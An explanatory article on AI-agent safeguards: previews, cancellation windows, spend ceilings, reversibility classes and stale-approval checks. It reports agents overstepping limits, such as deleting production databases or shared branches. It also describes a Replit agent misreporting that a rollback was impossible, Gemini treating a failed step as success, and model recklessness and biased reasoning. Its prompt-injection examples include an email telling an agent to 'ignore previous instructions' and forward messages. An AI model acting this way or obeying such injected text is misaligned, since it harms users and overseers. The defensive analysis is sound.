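# Previews, cancellation windows and spending limits as safeguards on AI agents

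## What are previews, cancellation windows and spend ceilings?

Previews, cancellation windows and spend ceilings are safeguards on AI agents, AI systems that send messages, change files and databases, and spend money on people's behalf. A preview, which programmers also call a dry run, shows what an action would do without doing it. A cancellation window is a fixed delay between the decision to act and the action, during which a person can stop it. A spend ceiling, enforced by a program outside the agent, limits how much the agent can spend on one action or in a given period. Familiar versions of these safeguards are the order summary before an online purchase, the few seconds in which an email program lets its user take back a message, and the daily limit on a bank card.

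### Agents and tool calls

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use to accomplish a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop in which it plans a step, carries it out, observes the result and adjusts the plan, repeating until it has finished or needs something from a person. In Anthropic's example, an agent handles a pile of receipts from a business trip. It reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the expense through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again.

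The tools are the programs and services the agent can use, such as email, a calendar or expense software. A tool call is a request to one of them, such as "send this email" or "run this command". The model only produces text, so it writes each tool call in a set format, which a surrounding program reads and carries out. Safeguards can act at this point because the surrounding program can show the request to someone, hold it for a while or refuse it.

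Anthropic uses the word "harness" for the instructions and guardrails around the model. A harness might include an instruction to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. That instruction works only if the model follows it, so it is weaker than a spend ceiling, which the payment program enforces regardless of the model's output.

Some safeguards of this general kind are already common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, though some actions are much harder to undo than others. Claude made these classifications using only the information visible in each individual call. Software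 engineering accounted for nearly half the sample and finance for a few percent at most, so the figures are weak evidence about agents that pay bills.

### One payment, from proposal to effect

A hypothetical company has an accounts agent that pays 50 supplier invoices a day. The invoices average $400, so the agent pays out about $20,000 on an ordinary day. The company holds every payment for 10 minutes, caps each payment at $2,000 and caps the day's total at $25,000.

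Suppose an agent reads a $400 invoice from a cleaning firm, checks it against the company's records and proposes a tool call to pay the firm today, into a specified account. A preview shows the proposed payment to a reviewer, the person who can stop it, before any money moves. It might include the payee, the account number, the amount and the balance that would remain.

Once the reviewer or a rule for routine payments approves the payment, it waits in a queue for 10 minutes. During that time the money is still in the company's account, and the reviewer can reconsider, or a colleague may notice that the company already paid this firm on Monday. The program then sends the payment to the bank, after which the company would have to ask for its money back. If invoices arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, about one every 10 minutes, the queue usually holds a single payment.

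The ceiling limits the total of many payments as well as the size of each one. Before releasing the $400, the payment program checks it against the $2,000 cap and the daily limit, and refuses the payment if it would break either. The preview and the cancellation window don't keep a running total, so a reviewer could look at 80 payments in a day, find each one reasonable, and never notice that together they came to far more than the company normally spends.

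With only the $2,000 cap on each payment, an agent that had gone badly wrong could send 50 payments at the maximum and lose $100,000 in a day. With the daily cap as well, the program would allow twelve such payments and refuse the thirteenth. On a normal day, the daily cap leaves $5,000 for extra invoices, or about a dozen of average size. But a forged invoice for $400 is under both limits, and only someone who looks at the payment itself has a chance of catching it.

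### Acting on a yes, or acting unless there is a no

Engineers have long asked where to put a person in such a sequence. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, considered the question for remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors. Full autonomy was beyond the technology of the time, so they set out the arrangements between manual control and a machine working alone. Their table ran to three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version with ten levels. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce and criticise the condensed version in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Its levels are paraphrased below.

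| Level | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and takes every action without help |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
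| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Level 5 is called management by consent, and level 6 management by exception. A person can stop the action under either, but the two levels differ in what happens when nobody responds. Suppose the company's only reviewer spends the afternoon in a meeting. Under management by consent, the agent's payments pile up and some suppliers are paid late. Under management by exception, every payment goes out ten minutes after the agent proposes it, including any duplicates and forgeries.

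A preview can accompany an approval prompt (a request for a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs), or it can stay on screen while a payment waits in the queue. A cancellation window produces management by exception when nobody has to approve first. When it follows an approval, it gives the company a second chance to catch a problem the approver missed.

At level 6 in the original 1978 table, as Johnson and colleagues quote it, the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". The later summary replaced this with a restricted time to veto. A system that gives its operator too little time to react, such as two seconds, would therefore qualify as level 6 only under the later wording. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the original scheme has no stop function among the operator's tasks, although the description requires one, and that level 6 implies a person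 who is monitoring the machine while it works. A 10-minute hold is therefore of little use without a working cancel button and somebody who knows that a payment is waiting.

### A limit that needs no one watching

The spend ceiling doesn't fit on this scale, because the title of the 1978 table limits it to "a single elemental decisive step" and a daily cap covers many steps. Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers applied the levels to whole systems of people and machines. They quote Sheridan's own remark that readers had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

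*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes three ways in which a machine or a human subordinate can have more autonomy. They can take on broader tasks, act with less review, or control more resources. A spending ceiling limits the third. As an example of a broader task, "Get me to LAX on Monday" leaves more open than an instruction to book a particular flight on a particular website. As an example of control over resources, a subordinate who may make $5,000 decisions on the company's credit line has more autonomy than one who must bring every decision over $100 to the boss.

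Approval and veto both belong to the second of these, the amount of review. Miller describes something close to a cancellation window, an "override" arrangement in which the subordinate may have to wait an agreed time before acting, and warns that nothing guarantees the supervisor can step in soon enough. A spend ceiling restricts resources, and once set, it needs no one's attention. The accounts agent cannot pay out more than $25,000 that day, even if the reviewer is asleep or approves everything without reading it.

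Miller's $100 threshold is also a sum of money, but unlike a spending cap, it sends large decisions to a person, so it depends on that person's attention as much as any other approval does. If the invented company routed payments over $2,000 to a manager, its cap would become an approval prompt for large invoices, and its value would depend on how carefully the manager read them.

A reviewer's attention is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. It treats this as a sign of approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, but grants that most of the prompts were probably for safe commands. Since August 2026, new sessions on several Claude Code plans have defaulted to an automated reviewer, a model that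 allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person.

### Why an agent might take a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent deleted the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. Anthropic considers this behaviour tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorised. An overeager accounts agent might pay a disputed invoice because the supplier had sent a third reminder.

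An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. It might take a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's work for its own. Another user in the log said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the list, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague. Anthropic files this case under parameters the agent inferred, but it also fits the description of an honest mistake. In an accounts office, the same mistake would be to pay the wrong one of two suppliers with nearly identical names.

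In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read in order to redirect it. In one example from Anthropic, an agent is searching a user's inbox, and one email contains an order to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. An accounts agent is badly exposed to this because anyone outside the company can send it an invoice. A hidden line of text in an invoice might give new bank details for a supplier the company has paid for years.

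The last cause is a misaligned model, classically one that pursues its own goal. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. But by September, after studying four incidents during security tests, it had judged that its models' behaviour reflected two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. On that evidence, the misalignment seen so far looks more like extreme overeagerness than a hidden plan, though this gives no reassurance about the damage it can do.

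Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action. A spend ceiling does this without anyone having to work out the cause. The $2,000 cap stops a $9,000 payment whether the agent misread a decimal point or obeyed a forged instruction. The cause matters more to a reviewer, because an honest mistake may leave an odd name or amount on the screen, while an attacker who plants a false invoice has good reason to make it look like the other 49.

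## Which agent actions can be undone?

The choice of safeguard depends on what someone could still repair after the agent acts. If the accounts agent files an invoice in the wrong folder, a clerk can move it, so the company loses little by letting the agent file invoices without asking. But once the agent has emailed a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the company cannot undo the disclosure, so any protection has to work before the email is sent.

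Engineers usually divide actions into three kinds. A reversible action, like moving a file, has an exact inverse. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further step can produce a result the person accepts, usually with some loss, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. An irreversible action can be neither reversed nor compensated for. The idea of compensation comes from database research of the 1980s, which paired each step of a long job with another step that counteracts it.

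*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies these categories to agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. If a new instruction conflicts with a reversible action, the agent can undo the action with little loss. If the action is compensable, the conflict always involves some loss, and if it is irreversible, the agent can't satisfy the new instruction in full. The paper proves this directly from its definitions, so we learn little about agents themselves from the proof, but it does show where improvement can come from. Toolmakers can add a way to cancel, and whoever plans the job can leave the irreversible steps until last, but a better model can't retrieve a settled payment.

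### Three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring exactly what existed before an agent's action. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The party responsible for the agent must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

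Sometimes only the service provider can undo a deletion, because the owner has no access to the surviving backup. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the developer alexeyondata describes using a coding agent to remove duplicate cloud resources one night in February 2026. The agent proposed a command that destroys everything listed in an infrastructure file, and the developer let it run. But the agent had earlier unpacked an old archive, and the file now described the live system. The command deleted a database holding two and a half years of students' coursework, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that the developer could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

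In a similar accident, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a customer of the cloud provider Railway. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups, but later restored the data. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that customers who deleted data through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the API took effect at once. The agent had found an access key on disk and used the API. Railway now keeps deleted data for 48 hours whichever route is used.

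The condition about outsiders is the hardest to meet once the agent has acted. The company's mail server may hold a perfect copy of an email, but a recipient who has read it can't unread it, as Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*.

### Five classes and a catalogue of tools

Waghmare and Sufi turn these conditions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested rule |
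|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
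| R4, irreversible | Nothing would suffice, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act without explicit authorisation |

A call's class depends on its most serious effect, and a call that the classifying program doesn't recognise goes into R4. The same tool can fall into different classes depending on how the agent uses it. For example, a file editor changes nothing in preview mode. The classes don't measure how much harm an action does. An agent that cancels a surgeon's appointments for a day may be able to rebook all of them, but the patients will still have to wait longer.

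Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft labels for 536 tools on 20 servers. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4, which is 57% of the 203 that change something. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible, but it counted calls, while Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once, however rarely agents use it. A programming agent may edit files hundreds of times for every message it sends to a customer.

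### What the built-in labels leave out

The servers in the catalogue use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It already lets a tool's maker label whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed environment. The protocol's maintainers explained these four labels in a March 2026 post. A program can use them to decide when to ask for confirmation. If the labels are missing, all four default to the worst case. The labels are only hints, since a malicious server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway.

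Even an accurate label omits who could restore the old state, at what cost and for how long. To measure this gap, Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own classes. Read-only tools became R0, tools that reach outside became R4, remaining destructive tools became R3, and all others became R1. No combination of labels produces R2, because the standard has no way to express compensation.

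Of the 481 tools that could be compared, 118, or about a quarter, had built-in labels that gave a different class from the catalogue. The labels were stricter in 85 cases and more lenient in 33. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent had to ask. Following the labels would add a prompt for 41 of these tools where the catalogue does not require one, and omit a required prompt for the other 20.

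These figures measure disagreement with a draft catalogue whose ratings are themselves uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and settled on a class for 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. No independent rater took part. Only 75 of the final ratings matched the catalogue, and 67 were stricter. The review confirmed 30 of 34 tools in R4 and 28 of 34 in R0, but only one of 31 in R1, the class that would let an agent change things without asking. It moved the other 30 into stricter classes, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A company that used the draft to decide which changes an agent could make without asking would therefore be relying on its least settled ratings.

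### A replay of recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether their scheme would have paused harmful actions. Using 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, they worked out where different rules would have made the agent stop and ask a person. The runs came from two standard test sets, one of which includes prompt injections. Attackers reached their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

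A simple rule that pauses the agent before any action that changes data but lets it read freely would have caught 18 of the 29, while the new scheme would have caught them all. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the new scheme would have produced 1,904 prompts and the simple rule 1,895.

The scheme's whole advantage over the simple rule comes from how it treats web pages. Once an agent has read data in a session, the scheme assigns R4 to any later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page counts as such a call because the request goes to someone else's computer and its address can contain private information. When the researchers treated web fetches as ordinary reading, the scheme caught 18 attacks, the same as the simple rule. The result supports the narrow but useful conclusion that some actions that look like reading also disclose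 data.

The replay provides no evidence that sorting actions by reversibility would reduce the number of prompts people face. Under either rule, about 85% of the harmless tasks that the agents had completed would have triggered at least one prompt. A rule that paused only for high-severity actions would have cut the prompts to 1,087, but it would have caught just 9 attacks. Because nobody was there to answer the prompts, the replay can't show how many of the 29 attacks a person would have refused.

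### When restoring a saved copy erases other work

Suppose a company keeps its payment terms in a shared file. A program saves a copy of the file, and then at 10:00 an agent wrongly changes the first paragraph. At 10:20 an employee corrects the third paragraph. At 10:30 someone notices the agent's mistake and restores the saved copy, which also erases the employee's correction.

Waghmare and Sufi staged this sequence with four small text files and three ways of undoing the agent's edit. All three worked when nobody had changed the file since that edit. When a colleague had changed it, restoring the whole copy erased the colleague's work every time, whether that work was in a separate paragraph or on the same line as the agent's edit.

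A more cautious method restores the copy only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. It always protected the colleague's work, but it left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only what the agent added. It succeeded in all four files when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, it also left the conflict for a person to resolve. The edits always came one after another, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if somebody is typing while the undo runs.

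The same thing happened in a database when an agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compares the system with its starting state would pass this undo. The test also needs to check that later work has survived. The result was worse in Git, a program that stores successive versions of code. A colleague had saved a version after the agent's, so the command to go back one step removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. Later work also accumulates, so a mistake found after a month is harder to undo cleanly than one found within an hour.

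### Saving what an undo will need

Some commands destroy the information needed to reverse them. A command to delete a database, for example, doesn't record what the database contained. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by building each tool in three parts. The first runs just before the action and saves whatever a reversal would need, which for a database means its structure and all its rows. The second performs the action. The third is a script that can restore the old state at any time until the agent's session is finalised, when the system discards the saved material.

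Commercial products already save prior state in a simpler form. Claude Code takes a snapshot before each of the user's requests and lets the user return to an earlier one from a menu. According to Anthropic's documentation, the snapshots cover changes made with the program's own file-editing tools. They leave out files that the agent changes or deletes by typing commands, and most edits by subagents, the helper agents it starts. By default, the program deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after it last saved one. Snapshots would not have restored the coursework database, because the agent wiped it out with a typed command and also because the database was on Amazon's computers.

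Undoing a mistake also requires knowing which actions it affected. If a forged account number enters the agent's records in March and someone discovers it in June, the company has to find every payment that relied on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that even fewer could undo effects outside the agent. Most of the systems don't record which actions followed from a stored fact.

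An agent that makes a mistake may be wrong about whether or how it can be undone. Vanlightly describes how an agent from the company Replit deleted a user's live database and then told him that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered his data. In another case, Google's Gemini command-line agent failed to create a folder, treated the attempt as successful, and lost a user's files by moving them one by one to the nonexistent folder. When asked to reverse this, it searched for the folder. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to depend on systems outside the agent, such as logs, stored versions and read-only backups.

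A person in charge of a rollback also needs to know what it won't undo. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that shows which completed steps it can restore and which it can't. It restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 automated trials, while two ordinary agents with no restore command did so in none of eight. In a separate study, 37 people felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more with this interface than with a chat window, although the agent's results were the same in both. Some of that trust may be premature, since two of the six automated restores failed.

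### Sent mail and completed payments

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, has no script for reversing external mail or payments. They mark the tools for these actions as unrecoverable, and CoAgent delays each call until the agents earlier in a fixed order have finished, so that no later change of plan can require undoing the call.

Saving a copy doesn't help here because someone else controls the effect. When the accounts agent pays $400 to the wrong firm, the company still knows its earlier balance, but restoring that figure would only make its ledger wrong. To recover the money, the company needs the firm or a bank to cooperate, and if the payee is a fraudster, they may already have spent it. If the payee returns the $400, the payment turns out to have been compensable, but the company couldn't have counted on that when it paid.

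Researchers disagree about how to classify sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Each view fits some messages. A correction can fix an email that gives the wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of an attached payroll file. A program that receives only the tool's name can't distinguish these cases, which is a reason to start with the stricter class, R4.

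A simple rule would be to refuse every action that lacks a good undo, and *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it. Before each call that changes something, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. It scores each step from 0 to 1, gives the sequence the score of its weakest step, and refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, a booking that the customer could cancel only by losing 30% of its value might score 0.70, so the agent could not make it.

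One study tested a rule that makes agents refuse actions with no good undo. It ran six models through simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. With the rule, average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points. But on the shop tasks, the score of the model that had done best without the rule fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure completed tasks and don't directly count any damage the refusals may have prevented. Still, many useful actions have no good undo, and an accounts agent under this rule would pay no invoices.

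## How does a preview work, and when is it wrong?

When an action can't be properly undone, the reviewer has to catch any mistake before the agent acts, often with only the preview as evidence. How far the preview can be trusted depends on what produced it. An agent may describe its own plan in words. A program may compare a system's current state with the state the agent proposes and list the differences. A program may also run the action as a trial, either on a copy of the system or on the real system in a way that lets it discard the result. Or a model may predict the outcome without running anything.

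### One deletion, previewed four ways

Suppose the accounts agent proposes to delete every supplier marked "inactive" from the company's database. Twelve rows match. The database also has a rule that deletes a supplier's contacts along with the supplier, and these 12 suppliers have 31 contacts between them.

| What produces the preview | What the reviewer might see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
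| The agent's own description | "I'll remove suppliers we no longer use" | Anything the agent has misunderstood or left out |
| A computed difference | A list of the 12 matching suppliers | The 31 contacts, unless the program takes the rule into account |
| A trial run | 12 suppliers and 31 contacts gone, then restored | Effects outside the database, and anything that differs between a copy and the original |
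| A model's simulation | "About 1,000 rows will be deleted" | The real number, if the model has no access to the database |

The agent's description can explain the purpose of a change, which a list of rows can't. A reviewer who reads that the agent means to remove unused suppliers may object that some inactive ones are only seasonal. But the description comes from the same model that may have made the mistake. The agent that destroyed the coursework database was working from the wrong infrastructure file, so its account of the command would probably have mentioned only duplicates, while a difference computed from the live system would have listed the database.

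Programmers can do a trial run inside a transaction, a group of changes that a database either keeps or discards as a whole. The program opens a transaction, runs the deletion, counts the missing rows and then discards the changes, which is called a rollback. Programmers can also run the trial on a copy of the database. This puts no load on the live system, but a copy made last night lacks any suppliers added this morning.

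Simulation is the easiest preview to add to an agent, since it needs only another call to a model. In the programming tutorial *Dry-Run*, Khan built one with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model. The model proposed a command, predicted its effects and rated how irreversible it was from 1 to 5. A fixed rule blocked any command rated 4 or above, and the model reviewed the rest.

Asked to delete old rows from a users table, the model predicted that it would delete about 1,000, although it had no database to inspect. It rated that deletion 5, adding a line to a notes file 2, and emailing 50 customers 1. The email should have been rated higher than the note, since only the note is easy to take back. The reviewing step then refused both the email and the note.

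Three tasks on one model don't show how common such errors are, and a newer model would probably rate the email more accurately. But no model can count rows it has no access to. Khan suggests basing the prediction on real data, or replacing it with a trial in an isolated environment or a rolled-back transaction. Simulation's advantage is that it can cover things no database contains. When Khan tested a simulation on a sales email to 50,000 subscribers, the model's objections included the chance that people would report it as spam. A reviewer might find this guess useful if the screen labels it as a guess.

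### Terraform's saved plans

Engineers who manage cloud computing have relied on computed previews for years. Terraform, a program from HashiCorp, creates, changes and deletes resources such as servers and databases so that they match a configuration file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform makes a plan by reading the current state of the resources, comparing it with the configuration, and proposing the actions that would remove the differences. It changes nothing until someone applies the plan.

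A user who only wants to preview changes gets what HashiCorp calls a speculative plan. Other people may change the system after the preview, so HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan before applying it. The user can also save a plan to a file and apply it later. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, Terraform then makes only the changes listed in the file, even if an automated process runs on several machines at different times.

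HashiCorp's *Command: apply* explains that Terraform applies a saved plan without prompting the user, because it treats passing in the file as approval. The user can't add planning options at that point because the file already contains the final decisions. Without a file, Terraform creates a new plan and asks the user to approve it. Either way, the program will attempt the same actions the reviewer read, which an agent's prose description can't guarantee.

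The plan still depends on an accurate reading of the current state. Users can skip this step to save time, but Terraform then ignores outside changes and may produce an incomplete or incorrect plan. According to IBM, newer versions report changes made outside Terraform only when those changes relate directly to something the plan would modify. This keeps the preview short, but a reviewer who sees no such report can't conclude that the rest of the system is unchanged.

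A detailed preview can also expose sensitive information. Terraform's saved preview file contains the full configuration in readable text, including any sensitive values that the program hides on screen. HashiCorp recommends treating the file as potentially sensitive, and the same caution applies when a company posts its agent's previews in a shared chat channel.

### Client-side and server-side dry runs

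In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, a client program on the user's computer normally sends a description of the wanted object to a server, which checks and stores it. *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the dry-run feature, describes two kinds of dry run. In a client-side dry run, the client prints the object it would send but sends nothing. In a server-side dry run, the server processes the request without saving the result.

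A user who sees only a client-side preview may approve something quite different from what the server will store. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) points out that the server fills in default values, which may surprise the user, and that other programs may alter or reject the request before the server stores it. The server also merges the request with any existing object, and the result, such as the order of a merged list, can be hard to predict.

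In a server-side dry run, the server goes through all of these stages and returns the object it would have stored, or the error it would have given. A related command, kubectl diff, compares that object with the live one and shows only the differences.

Some of the programs that examine requests have side effects, such as adjusting a quota, so a dry run could change something real. To prevent this, the Kubernetes server rejects any dry run that would trigger such a program, unless the program has declared that it can handle dry runs safely. When the server rejects a dry run, the user gets no preview.

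Even a server-side preview can differ from the real result. According to the current Kubernetes documentation, generated values, such as an object's unique identifier or a service's assigned network address, will probably be different in the real run. An agent that copied an address from the preview into another system's settings would probably be using the wrong one.

Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request. An agent that can preview a deletion can therefore carry it out, unless another safeguard prevents it.

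Dry runs also have trouble with steps that depend on earlier ones. The client sends a separate request for each object, and during a dry run the server saves none of them. If the first request would create a workspace and the second would put a program in it, the server has to check the second request without the workspace. Agents' tasks often consist of steps like these. To preview the tenth step properly, a company needs a test environment where the first nine have actually been carried out. Otherwise, it has to accept a prediction.

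### Plans and pending actions in agent products

Agent products usually show users either a written plan before the work starts or a single action just before it runs. Claude Code can do both. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in which the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. In most sessions, the program blocks edits to the user's code until the user approves the plan. The user can rewrite the plan, ask for changes or approve it. After approving it, the user can review each edit or leave the edits to the automated reviewer.

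The previews in Terraform and Claude Code are both called plans, but they contain different things. A saved Terraform plan lists the changes the program will make. In Claude Code, the plan is text, and the agent writes the actual edits after the user approves it. A user who approves the plan and then lets the edits through automatically does not see them before they are made.

Other coding agents have a similar mode. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends the mode for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, but not for obvious bug fixes. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes an agent that can run database commands in its normal mode but can only read while it plans.

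Some agents start work without giving the user a plan to approve. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes two versions of its browser agent. In the older one, the user approves a list of websites and the intended approach, and the agent must ask before it uses any other site. The newer one starts without a plan. Its default is automatic review, but users can choose manual approval, which makes it ask before each action. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent called Work that also starts at once, shows its steps as it goes, and asks before it creates, changes, sends or deletes anything in a connected service. Users can open any tool call to see its inputs. Mistral advises them to check recipients and content before they approve, because the stop button may come too late, and to consider an action done once it has reached the outside system.

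ChatGPT's prompts depend on what the agent is using. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that shows the app and the proposed action. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that an agent working through a remote browser asks in the conversation before steps such as confirming a booking or making a payment. Before the agent shares sensitive information with a website, it explains what it will share, where the information will go and why, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

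These prompts are more useful if they show the tool call's actual contents, since a model's paraphrase can repeat the model's mistake. In *Human-in-the-loop for every write tool*, a post on a software vendor's blog, Chi recommends that an email prompt show the recipient, subject, first line and attachment names. For a batch of 217 emails, Chi suggests a single prompt with the recipient list, three sample messages and a link to the full preview. A reviewer could easily spot the wrong recipient list, but would probably miss a mistake in one of the other 214 messages.

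A preview that shows exact contents can still mislead if the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless.

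Hossain and colleagues propose a screen that shows the user's original restriction beside the pending action and the history of the file. A separate program records the agent's tool calls and supplies the facts on the screen, which marks missing evidence as missing instead of treating it as safe. In automated tests, the program detected 89.2% of 120 cases in which the agent was about to break a restriction. In the other cases, about one in nine, a reviewer relying on the program would have received no warning.

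### How 12 rows become 400

A preview can be accurate when the reviewer receives it and wrong by the time the action runs. The supplier deletion could go like this:

1. At 2:00 the agent proposes the command `DELETE FROM suppliers WHERE status = 'inactive'`. A program counts the matching rows, and the preview shows 12.
2. At 2:04 a colleague who is moving suppliers to a new payment system marks 388 of them inactive for the afternoon, so that nobody pays them twice.
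3. At 2:10 the reviewer comes back from a phone call, sees 12 rows and approves.
4. The database runs the command. It looks for inactive suppliers again, finds 400 and deletes them all.

The database ran exactly the command the reviewer approved. But the command identified suppliers by a condition instead of listing them, and the database worked out which rows met that condition only when it ran the command. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the facts changed between the check and the action that relied on it.

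Agents that operate a computer through its screen have the same problem over much shorter intervals. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that windows change on their own and permission prompts can appear after the agent has formed a plan. If a new window opens just before a click, the click may land on a different button.

### Tying an approval to one action and one state

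The remedy is to make an approval valid only for a specific action under specific conditions. The program that carries out tool calls can store the exact arguments the reviewer saw, including the command, database, recipient and amount, and refuse to run anything else. If the agent later widens the deletion to "inactive or unverified" suppliers, it has to ask again. Claude Code has a version of this for automated review. It can deny an action if another program changes the action's input after the review.

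Payment companies do something similar. For purchases made through ChatGPT, PayPal issues a single-use token that is tied to one merchant and has configurable limits on amount and time. With a token like this for the cleaning firm's $400, the accounts agent couldn't pay another firm or pay the same one twice. Hossain and colleagues note that the action that runs can be made to differ from the one a person approved, so a program that the agent cannot alter should compare the two.

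Keeping the arguments fixed would not have saved the 388 suppliers, because the command never changed. The approval also has to depend on the state of the data. The simplest way is to record the IDs of the 12 rows in the preview and delete only those. But if the colleague had reactivated one of the 12 at 2:07, the program would still delete it. To catch such changes, the program also needs a version number for each row that goes up with every edit. When the command runs, the program checks that all 12 rows are still at the versions the reviewer saw.

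A cruder safeguard is to run the original command in a transaction, count the deleted rows and roll back if there aren't exactly 12. That would have caught the 400. It would fail if one of the 12 suppliers had become active since the preview and another supplier had become inactive, because the count would still be 12 but would include a supplier that wasn't in the preview.

Established systems already refuse outdated requests. Kubernetes gives each object a version and returns an error if a client tries to replace an object using an old one. Terraform makes a similar check against its own records. In kansberry's thread on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a user called apparentlymart explains that Terraform numbers each new snapshot of its records, and a saved plan includes the number of the snapshot it came from. Terraform refuses to apply the plan unless that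 number matches the latest snapshot.

The number reflects changes in Terraform's records, not in the cloud itself. If someone deletes a server through the cloud provider's website, Terraform makes no new snapshot, so the old plan still passes this check. HashiCorp recommends that anyone who turns off the approval prompt make sure nobody can change the system outside Terraform.

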